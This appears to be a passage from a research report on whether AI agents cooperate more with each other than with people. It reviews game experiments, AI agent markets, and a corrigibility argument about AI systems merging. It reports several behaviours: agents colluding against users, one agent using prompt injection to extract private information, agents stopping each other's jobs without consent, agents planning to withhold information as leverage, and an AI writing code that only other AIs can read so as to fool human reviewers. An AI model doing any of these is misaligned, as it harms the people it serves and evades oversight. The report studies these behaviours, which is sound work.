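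This limits how much copying can help trade. A buyer and a seller have different jobs and different instructions from their companies, so a buyer cannot infer from its own decision to pay that the seller will ship thick cardboard. They may also want different things, like the copies in Anthropic's translation experiment that disabled each other's accounts. The argument from copies works better for agents that face the same choice, such as several sellers deciding whether to keep prices high. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

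### Merging into one system

Two AI systems that merged would no longer have to trust each other. Each system has a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet the system's goals. To merge, the two systems would build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their scores, check that it does, and hand everything they control over to it.

Suppose one AI manages a dam's power station and another manages irrigation from the same reservoir. If they fight over the water, each scores 2. One plan would give the power AI 8 and the irrigation AI 4, and another would give them 5 and 7. Suppose they merge into a successor that puts weight *w* on the power AI's score and 1 − *w* on the irrigation AI's. The successor scores the first plan at 4 + 4*w* and the second at 7 − 2*w*, so it chooses the first if *w* is above one half and the second if *w* is below. Both AIs prefer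 either plan to a fight, and once they have merged, neither is left to break the agreement. But they must first agree on *w*, which determines who gains more.

Many researchers want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change it. In the 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not, since the successor would have to either accept human control or reject it. If merging brought large advantages, AI systems under human control would miss out on them. People could then lose out both as partners of AI and as owners of AI that other AI will not merge with.

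No current AI system merges in this way. Language models have no explicit utility function to put into the sum, but merging might not require one. Two systems could negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it, or they could run side by side, each score every option, and add their scores. With either method, each side would still have to verify what the merged system will do, which is hard for the same reasons that verifying any neural network is hard.

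### Whether people could join such deals

Some writers on AI safety argue that people could not take part in agreements of this kind with a very capable AI. Suppose a person can release such an AI from a sealed computer, and it promises half of everything it later gains in return. Once released, it would have to give up a great deal to keep the promise, so it has a reason to be the kind of system that keeps it only if the person's decision depends on whether it will. A person who reads the code without fully understanding it, and releases the AI anyway, would release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one, and the treacherous one would keep everything.

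In the table above, this person is a reader with a *q* of 0.5, whose judgement is no better than a coin toss. The AI has some incentive to make itself readable, but more incentive to look trustworthy to a reader it can fool. It might arrange its code so that only other AI systems can follow it. And anyone who could verify that an AI would honour a complicated bargain could probably build an AI that helped people without a bargain.

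Goodwill from humans would not solve this, because an AI has no reason to reciprocate if its partner cooperates regardless. Glass's tournament shows the problem on a small scale: four of the nine rules took everything from the player that always shared. One of the four, which finished a close second, did so to punish that player for subsidising exploiters. But the other five rules shared with the player, so conditional cooperation does not always mean exploiting generous partners.

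The argument is most convincing when a person must make a single irreversible decision about a system much more capable than they are. It is less convincing for ordinary trade, where someone who buys boxes from an AI supplier can open a carton before paying, withhold the next order or sue. The buyer can base these responses on what the supplier did, without reading its code. These methods stop working if the AI becomes powerful enough to ignore lost business and court orders.

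### Can AI systems read each other at all?

The programs in Tennenholtz's game are short, while a modern AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. An AI that reads another model's weights to find out whether it will keep a promise may learn as little as a person would from someone else's brain scan. Similar training does not obviously help either, because humans are more alike than AI models from different companies and still cheat each other. A more capable AI may be better at interpreting networks, but the networks it has to read may also be more complex.

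Agents could avoid the problem by trusting something simpler than themselves. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the agents were large networks, but each submitted a short Python program to play for it. Two companies' agents could likewise put a payment under the control of a short program that releases it when the boxes arrive. The other side would then need to understand only that program, which a person could also do, if necessary with help from a programmer or an AI assistant. An assistant would narrow the gap in legibility, but the person would have to trust it.

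Another reply is that AI systems may eventually become very good at making commitments, but that this ability will probably grow gradually and vary between systems. People would then see agents cooperating more closely and have time to respond before many agents could act as one. Duclaux and colleagues' result is a reason for caution. In their model, information improved gradually, but cooperation went from none to complete when transparency rose by one percentage point. If real agents behaved similarly, people who tracked only how often agents cooperate might get little warning. It would be safer to track how much agents can learn about each other.

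### Promises that do not depend on code

People already make binding promises without reading any code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the usual human methods work between language models. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four social dilemmas in every possible pairing, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

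| Method | How it worked | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no further contact | 7% |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with their past moves on view | 23–32% |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation | A mediator with published rules plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts | Binding payments that depend on each player's moves | 80% |

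The models proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, cooperation came close to 100% with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 2% without any of them. Selfish models can therefore cooperate very well, but mostly only when something makes their promises reliable.

This supports premise 2's claim that commitment matters, but not its claim that people cannot match it. People already use all four methods in business, and none of them requires an agent to read another's code. The experiment had no human players, so it does not show whether the models would have accepted a contract from a person as readily. It also enforced every contract automatically and at no cost. A contract with a human supplier is enforceable too, but suing over a $5,000 order of boxes could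 easily cost more than the order was worth.

Reputation, often the cheapest option for a small human seller, did worst of the four. The models achieved 32% when they saw only their partners' past moves, but 23% when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a newcomer that had no record. If deployed agents treat reputations the same way, a long history of honest dealing may help a human seller less than a contract that software can enforce.

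## Laboratory games: do models cooperate more with machines than with people?

Premise 3 is that AI agents direct their cooperation towards each other. The experiments with contracts and repeated dealings had no human players, so they could not test this. Testing it requires games that differ only in whether the partner is an AI or a human.

### The experiment that would settle the question

The ideal experiment gives each player, AI or human, both AI and human partners. It also separates the partner's label (what the researchers tell the player about the partner) from the partner's behaviour.

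The separation matters because many players respond to what their partner does. Suppose a purchasing agent plays *tit for tat*, cooperating first and then copying its partner's previous move. If AI sellers cooperate 90% of the time and human sellers 60%, the agent will cooperate with each group at about the same rate as that group does. It will therefore cooperate with AI sellers about 30 percentage points more often, even though it ignores whether its partner is a person.

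To isolate the label, researchers can have one AI system choose the moves for every partner, and tell half the players that their partner is a human. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Told the partner is an AI | Told the partner is a human | Partner identity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI players cooperate** | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| **Human players cooperate** | 50% | 56% | −6 points |

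These are four of eight combinations. In the other four, real people make the partner's moves, again under both labels. Comparing the two sets shows how much the partner's behaviour adds to the effect of the label.

A high cooperation rate between models, like Qwen 2.5 7B's in Gao and Raffo's games, covers only one of the eight conditions. The comparison also has to include human players. If people and models both cooperated 10 points more with partners labelled as AI, the cause might be AI's reputation for reliability rather than a special bond between machines.

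AI agents could exclude people either because they are labelled as human or because of how they behave. Developers could train away a response to the label, or marketplaces could hide the label. But if agents are responding to behaviour, people would have to become more reliable partners.

The full experiment would be expensive to run with human players. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in a single-round game, researchers would need roughly 1,100 players for each label, assuming about half of them cooperate. Models can play that many games cheaply, but researchers usually recruit far fewer people and have each of them play many rounds.

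### How often models and people cooperate

Most studies compare models with people without having them play each other. Teo (2026) reviewed fifteen such comparisons in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* and found that models were generally fairer and more cooperative than people. The only exact figures for the prisoner's dilemma were for GPT-3.5, which cooperated 65% of the time in a single round, compared with 37% for people. Teo worked largely from abstracts, which rarely gave the size of a difference, and many of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

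Newer models play differently. Kundu and colleagues ran a single round without mentioning similarity, and eight of their nine models defected almost every time; the exception was GPT-4o, the oldest. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

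In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used nine open models to repeat an earlier experiment in which more than 600 people on a grid each played their four neighbours at once. They told the models that their neighbours were human, and studied Llama 4 in most detail because its overall cooperation rate was closest to the human one.

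| Game | People | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 37% | 65% (GPT-3.5) | Teo |
| One round | not tested | about 0% (eight of nine models) | Kundu and colleagues |
| Ten rounds, same partner | not tested | 1.5–71.5% (25 models) | Affonso |
| 100 rounds, same partner | 56% | 28–100% (five models) | Gao and Raffo |
| 100 rounds, changing partners | 28.5% | 50–100% (five models) | Gao and Raffo |
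| Grid, same neighbours | 37% | 29% (Llama 4) | Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% | 24% (Llama 4) | Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues |

The table does not show that models generally cooperate more or less than people. The human rate depends heavily on the game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) takes its benchmark from human data in which people cooperated 9% of the time in a single round and 38% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. Affonso compares the models' ten-round games with a 37% average from people's single-round games, so a model that scores above 37% may not have cooperated more than people would in the same game.

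The game matters just as much for models. Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time in Kundu and colleagues' single-round game but cooperated 57% of the time in Affonso's ten-round game. A related model, Gemini 3 Pro, cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people.

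In Affonso's data, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four largest models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Knowing which model a potential partner is would therefore help an agent find reliable partners more than knowing whether the partner is a machine.

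People responded more sensibly than Gao and Raffo's small models when partners kept changing. People's cooperation rate fell by half, because a player who will never meet the same partner again has less to gain from being trusted. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each condition only once, so Phi's increase could be due to chance.

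On the grid, individual cooperation rates varied more among people than among copies of Llama 4, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points respectively. Even where average rates are equal, a cautious agent might prefer a partner likely to behave close to the average over one that could cooperate far more or far less. People could offset this disadvantage with a record of past deals that shows how cooperative they are.

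### Where models do worse than people

Some games require coordination more than generosity. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but each prefers a different place, so the fair solution over many rounds is to take turns. One of the studies in Teo's review found that GPT-4 and other models played this game worse than people did. Copies of one model also struggle when they need to make different choices, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found no sign that larger models do better. Some models benefited in pairs from knowing that they faced a copy of themselves, but this benefit did not reliably extend to teams.

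Models can also be slow to work out a partner's habits. Zheng and colleagues had six models from 2024 and 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs that people had also faced. One program repeated its move after losing, and after winning switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People won about six more rounds than they lost against it, while the models lost about six more than they won. Only Claude 3.7 came out ahead, by a small margin. The models did better than people against the other program. Rock-paper-scissors has no cooperative move, but a trader who misses a pattern in a supplier's behaviour may also misjudge whether to trust that supplier.

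Some models fail to cooperate with other AI agents even when helping has no downside for them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had to share what they knew to complete a task, and sharing put them at no disadvantage, but the weaker performers held back. The 8,807 notes that agents wrote to themselves before acting included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the failures. This is evidence against a general loyalty among AI agents, which should be easiest to see when helping has no downside.

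### Telling a model that its partner is human

The most direct test of whether models favour machines over people is an allocation game. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, sorted 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent repeatedly divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, the middle one close to an even split. The agents kept no points themselves, so any tilt towards one recipient was favouritism.

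When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group. In the version where one side's gain equalled the other's loss, the average choice gave about 15 points to a member of the agent's own group and 9 to an outsider. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared, and each side got about 12. Two other sets of payoffs gave the same pattern. The agents therefore treated human outsiders better than AI outsiders, which is the opposite of what premise 3 implies.

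Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing to favour their own group, and also learn a separate norm of treating people fairly, which they apply only when they think a person is present. The favouritism returned when the researchers planted a false belief in the agents that the other group was not really human. Relying on this belief is a weakness in practice, because a purchasing agent that receives an email from a sales manager may have no proof that a person wrote it. The game also differs from trade, because nobody could cheat the allocator and it lost nothing by being fair.

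Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used a trust game, in which generosity is risky. A model starts with $10 and sends some or all of it to a partner. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. If the model sends all $10, it ends up with $15 if the partner returns half of the tripled amount, and with nothing if the partner returns nothing.

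The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described the same tasks but with users who mostly wanted to exploit others. Copies trained on the exploitative set sent less money to people, and to partners described as users of AI assistants, than copies trained on the helpful set. The difference was smaller when the partner was an AI agent.

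The gap widened when the prompt included a record of the partner's past behaviour. After ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the models sent:

| Training documents | To a person | To a random device with the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Users mostly help others | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Users mostly exploit others | $0.08 | $7.19 |

In the second row, a model trusted a machine more than a person, but that behavior came from the researchers' training, and the machine was a random device, not an AI agent. A low return from the device may have been due to chance, whereas a person chose how much to return. The result also varied between models. After training on the exploitative documents, OLMo sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device, but after training on the helpful ones it sent the device even more, $6.50.

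The study is better evidence about how a preference for machines could arise. Beliefs about users shifted even when the exploitative documents made up 1% of the training text. Future models will probably train on the reports AI companies publish about fraud and other misuse of their products. A model trained on a lot of text about human misuse, and less about misbehaving AI agents, could become warier of people without anyone intending it.

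### Telling a model that its partner is itself

Several researchers have varied which AI a model is told it is facing. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a two-player public goods game, a social dilemma in which players choose how much to cooperate. In each of 20 rounds, each player gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a contributed point returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it but adds 1.6 to the two players' total.

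Each model was told either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. GPT-4o actually always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 always played Qwen3. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself. In these games, both players had the same instruction, either to prioritise the common good or to maximise their own score.

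| Model | Common good, first wording | Own score, first wording | Common good, new wording | Own score, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Under the first wording, thinking of the partner as a copy of themselves made all four models less generous if they had a cooperative goal and more generous if they had a selfish one. Models with a selfish goal may have expected more cooperation from a copy, while those with a cooperative goal expected less. But the effect nearly disappeared in a second version of the experiment, where Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked for reasons. For two of the models, it sometimes reversed.

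In a third version, four real copies of each model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with the cooperative instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, the opposite of its result in the two-player games. None of the three versions included a partner labelled as human, so they show that labels can change a model's behaviour but not that models cooperate more with AI than with people.

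Kundu and colleagues identify a possible reason for models to cooperate more with each other than with people. When models read another model's reasoning and judged how similar it was to their own, they consistently rated it as very similar, and they cooperated more consistently than when they received a similarity score based on test answers. If models judged people's reasoning to be less like their own, they would cooperate less with people, purely out of self-interest. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't show models a person's reasoning. Kundu and colleagues also cite work in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason the same way, not on whether the partner was the same model. A person who explained a decision in terms familiar to a model might therefore get some of the same cooperation.

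### The preference for AI-written text

The strongest sign of a preference for AI comes from a study of unlabeled advertisements by Laurito and colleagues (PNAS, 2025). GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 advertisement about 60 percentage points more often than human judges did. That gap is much larger than any effect that a partner's label had on people in the experiments below. The human judges are an important control because, if they had also preferred the AI's advertisements, the most likely explanation would have been that the advertisements were better.

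Earlier work suggests one reason for such a preference. Long and Teplica describe a 2024 experiment in which models could tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Models trained to recognise their own writing better also favoured it more. In a different experiment that year, models could not consistently pick out their own answers to a set of questions, and seemed to choose whichever answer they judged best. A model may therefore favour familiar writing because it seems better, without recognising that a machine wrote it.

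People could easily get around this kind of preference. A sales manager could ask a model to rewrite the firm's product descriptions, and the purchasing agent would then have no human style to penalize. But the manager would need access to a suitable model, and a preference for one model's writing could also disadvantage people who use competing models. The preference also matters less for standard goods, because a purchasing agent that compares boxes by price, size and delivery date has little prose to judge.

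### How people treat AI partners

People's behaviour could also affect how well they do with AI agents. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Most played GPT-5.2, and one group played other people. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without messages, 84% with a chat before the first round, and 85% with a chat before every round.

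The group who played other people also chatted before every round, and cooperated about 8 points less than those who played the AI. The difference was barely significant overall and was indistinguishable from zero by the last three of the seven games. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people who can talk to an AI cooperate with it less than with a person. No group played other people without chat, so it is unclear whether the 49% reflects a reluctance to cooperate with machines or just the difficulty of cooperating without talking.

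The chat could determine whether a person is worth dealing with. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma with an exit, walking away earns 2. A deal with a person who cooperates 49% of the time is worth 1.47, so an honest agent should leave. At 84%, the deal is worth 2.52, and the agent should accept if the transaction cost is below 0.52. Anwar and Georgalos's game had somewhat different payoffs, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that agents may trade with far more people in a market where they can exchange a few messages than in one where they can only click "buy" and "sell".

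Although the totals were similar, people played differently against the AI than against each other. When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit for tat, at 40%, and nobody appeared to use it against the AI. Against the AI, 40% seemed to cooperate whatever happened, compared with 15% against a person. Partners rarely defected in these games, so it is hard to tell someone who would always cooperate from someone who would have stopped if their partner had defected. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, a person had almost always defected first, and the AI then punished for longer than people did. An agent that learned from such games could reasonably treat people as riskier partners than AIs.

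A smaller experiment did find reluctance to cooperate with opponents labelled as AI. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people each play three 50-round games, with the same payoffs as in the first section of this report and no communication. They told each participant that one opponent was a human, one a language model and one a rule-based AI, but GPT-4 Turbo played all three roles, so only the label differed. People cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed human, 47.7% with the supposed language model and 47.5% with the supposed rule-based AI. They also took about 14% longer to decide when playing the supposed human than when playing the supposed language model.

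The six-point gap came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed human and 51% with the language model. A result that depends on 15 people could easily change with a different group, but this one fits a larger experiment that *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises, in which people showed less trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination when they knew they faced a language model.

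People may cooperate less with machines out of distrust, which a good record could overcome, or out of a willingness to exploit them. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study of single-round games without communication, in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about taking advantage of it. Making an AI more trustworthy would not remove this willingness to exploit it, and might make exploitation more tempting.

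### Whether people's reluctance could cause a gap

AI agents with no bias could still cooperate less with people if people were reluctant to cooperate with them. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models tended to settle into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents and to defect more against opponents that mostly defected. An agent that played pure tit for tat against Jiang and colleagues' participants would cooperate about 54% of the time if the participants thought it was human, and about 48% if they knew it was a language model. The agent would appear to favour partners who did not know what it was, although it followed the same rule with everyone.

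This could explain only a modest gap, and Anwar and Georgalos's results suggest that a short conversation might remove it. It also cannot explain what the models did in the allocation game or the trust game, because no people took part in either and the models responded only to descriptions of them. Nor does it apply to the advertisements, since the people who wrote them had no contact with the model that judged them.

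Reluctance could still matter a lot in trade. A human sales manager who thinks it is acceptable to cheat AI purchasing agents may send thinner cardboard to a firm that uses one. If the agent shares its records with other agents, honest human suppliers could lose orders because of what the manager did.

### Small stakes and changing models

The sums in these games were small or imaginary. Jiang and colleagues paid participants according to their scores, but the models played for points they could not spend, and the $10 in the trust game existed only in a prompt. A company that deploys a purchasing agent may instruct it to protect real money and judge it by the results. That could make the agent more careful with all unfamiliar partners, or lead it to favour the partners that have cost the company least.

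Models may also recognise the game. Teo argues that models learn the standard solutions to famous games from textbooks and exam answers, so they can repeat a solution without weighing the situation. Researchers try to prevent this by disguising the choices. Gao and Raffo called them blue and yellow, and Affonso gave them arbitrary letters, but GPT-5 Nano still explained a defection by calling it the dominant strategy, the textbook term for a move that is best whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on Long and Teplica's setup, and once complained about getting a seventh reminder of the rules. A real order for cardboard comes with no table of payoffs, so a model that defects in a recognisable game may still deal honestly with a supplier.

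Models change faster than researchers can test them. Anwar and Georgalos had people play GPT-5.2, but checked the grammar of their paper with the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Jiang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated half the time, while the newer GPT-5 Nano almost never did. A model's response to its partner's label could change just as much between versions, so companies that deploy agents would need to test it with every upgrade.

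## What AI agents did when they met in markets and shared systems

A laboratory game usually assigns each player a partner and allows only a few moves. In a market, an agent can look for a better partner, make a counter-offer or leave, and the goods may be real. This makes markets and shared computer systems a harder test of premise 3, the claim that AI agents direct their cooperation towards each other. If the claim is true, agents should deal smoothly with each other and treat human partners worse. Experiments now provide a good deal of evidence on dealings between agents, but they rarely include people as partners.

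### Two markets in Anthropic's offices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each employee chatted with Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and for how much. A Claude agent with $100 to spend then traded for them on the company's Slack and could not consult them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

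The agents found partners and settled prices in ordinary English, without a commerce protocol. Trade between agents therefore doesn't depend on the formal protocols described earlier. A person could have read the same listings and made offers, but Anthropic reserved the market for agents, so the results include no comparison between human and AI partners.

One deal looks a little like favouritism, but the evidence is only a friendly remark about a $3 purchase. An employee had told Claude to buy itself a gift for under $5, and the agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that they were for Claude. The seller's agent replied that sending them to a fellow Claude felt "cosmically correct". Other agents talked as if they were people. One blamed a slow reply on moving house, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. An agent that receives such a message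 may not know whether its partner is an AI or a human, which would make it hard to favour either.

Anthropic also ran three extra copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each participant's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

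The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap probably exaggerates Haiku's weakness as a buyer, since the like-for-like figure is $2.45. Opus still clearly got the better of Haiku. Both are Claude models from the same company, but any affinity between them did not stop the stronger one from taking more of the money. There were no human traders, so we cannot tell whether Opus would have been harder on people.

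Anthropic followed this with a more controlled market for books, described in *Project Swap* (September 2026). Employees in six offices each gave away one book, spent five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for another. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first experiment, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

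Instructions still had some effect on the book trades. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. Every agent was trading for an employee, so both the loss and the benefit went to people, which makes this a poor example of AI agents looking after each other.

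### The gap between an agent and its principal

Anthropic concluded that the agents in Project Swap traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. Each employee had ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent predicted that person's taste. The agent put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as the employee did.

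Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents ordered about 27 of them correctly. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat, but an agent that guessed would get 22 or 23 right. Project Deal had a similar problem when one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

People who trade for themselves know their own tastes, which gives them an advantage over an agent when choosing a book or a sofa. This advantage is smaller for cardboard boxes, because a firm can write down the size, price and delivery date it needs. If agents do crowd people out of markets, this is therefore more likely to start with standard goods than with goods that depend on taste.

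An agent could ask its principal more questions, but it would have to wait for a person to answer. In a negotiation with 30 rounds of offers, an agent that checked before every round would lose most of the time it saved by dealing with another machine. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic is considering how often agents should check with users. The company has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This would move the user's work to the start, as AP2's mandates do for payments.

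Principals may also fail to notice when an agent serves them badly. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants in Project Deal rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku, though some may have liked those goods more. A principal who cannot recognise a poor deal has little reason to correct the agent or pay for a better one.

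In both markets, then, the main problems arose between agents and people. This may not hold elsewhere, because the participants were colleagues at an AI company and had little reason to set their agents against each other. Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal especially competitive, and it expects companies to give their agents different incentives.

### Agents that manipulate other agents

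An earlier simulation, Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), connected customers' agents with the agents of businesses that could gain from misleading customers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises its finding that the business agents could manipulate the customer agents. The simulation also showed the first-offer bias described at the start of this report, which let a fast seller win with a worse product.

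Since then, researchers have moved from simulated shoppers to real people and goods, and developers have released several generations of stronger models, but manipulation is still a problem. 凤凰网科技 describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents, on matters such as job contracts and leases. In one, an agent tried to extract private information through *prompt injection*, planting text that the other agent will treat as an instruction.

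An agent that can be tricked this way has good reason to be wary of other agents. Anthropic reportedly wants its agents to be sceptical but not paranoid, and is working out negotiating norms for them. A person negotiating directly can still be deceived, but not by prompt injection. A company with valuable secrets may therefore prefer to keep people in its most sensitive negotiations, even if an agent would be faster.

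### Separate agents with a shared resource

Agents for different people may also have to share something that none of them owns. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two ways of serving a group of simulated users. In one, a single agent, called a coordinator, handled everyone's requests. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, each with too little of a resource to satisfy everyone.

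The table shows results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
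| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

A fourth set of scenarios involved group food orders and bookings in which one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The computing budget caused the most trouble. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight, and the budget could not cover all the jobs. In larger groups, a larger share of agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 25% did in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank each other's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Groups often got more valuable work done when agents interfered, but the researchers whose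 jobs were stopped would have had good reason to complain.

Agents sometimes did worse when they could message each other. In one test, agents representing 17 to 52 patients had to fit the urgent cases into a clinic's full calendar. In matched runs, Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time with messaging and 81% without it. They could read shared patient notes either way, so the messages may have added more distraction than information.

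Fairly simple fixes solved much of this. In the queue for software changes, the researchers told every agent which changes mattered most and had a lead agent drop the least important ones. The score rose to 97% for both Claude models. In the clinic, they told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The agents could evidently cooperate, but they often failed to act on the priorities until someone stated them.

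These results suggest that AI agents do not cooperate effortlessly. They do not show that an agent would do better with a human partner, because the comparison was with a single AI agent. Sixteen people sharing a computing budget overnight might do worse than sixteen agents because people need to sleep.

The successful coordinator resembles the merged systems discussed earlier, because it weighs several parties' requests and makes one decision. But nobody has to combine two AI systems or verify their successor. The parties only have to agree to use the same agent, which is easy enough for friends ordering dinner but harder for a buyer and a supplier, who would each worry that the agent favoured the other.

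### Teams that share a goal

Agents within one organisation have fewer conflicting instructions, but they can fail in other ways. Paliskara and colleagues cite work by Shen and others in which teams of agents ran simulated consulting and software firms. The teams were more effective than single agents but less aligned, meaning they strayed further from the conduct their developers wanted.

One possible reason is that each agent leaves the checking to the others. Paliskara and colleagues suspect something similar in their computing-budget scenarios, where no agent seemed to take responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a lead agent in those scenarios raised the Claude models' scores at every group size. Whatever the cause, a team of agents can do its work well and still fail to protect the people its work affects, which would give outsiders reason to worry even if the agents had no preference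 for AI partners.

Teams do best when the work divides easily. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's August study, describes 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison favors the team, which produced about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same resources per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team found many that the separate agents missed.

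In the same study, each agent had only some of the facts needed for a decision. Even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. Anthropic observes that agents work well together when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and result, but have more trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Trade between companies is closer to dealing with peers, although a simple order for boxes has much in common with using a tool.

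### A town of 100 agents

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a model of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. The agents could work, run businesses, set prices and invite each other to talk. Between 94% and 97% of the invitations failed, while about 96% of economic actions succeeded. The failed invitations are only weak evidence that the agents were unwilling to cooperate.

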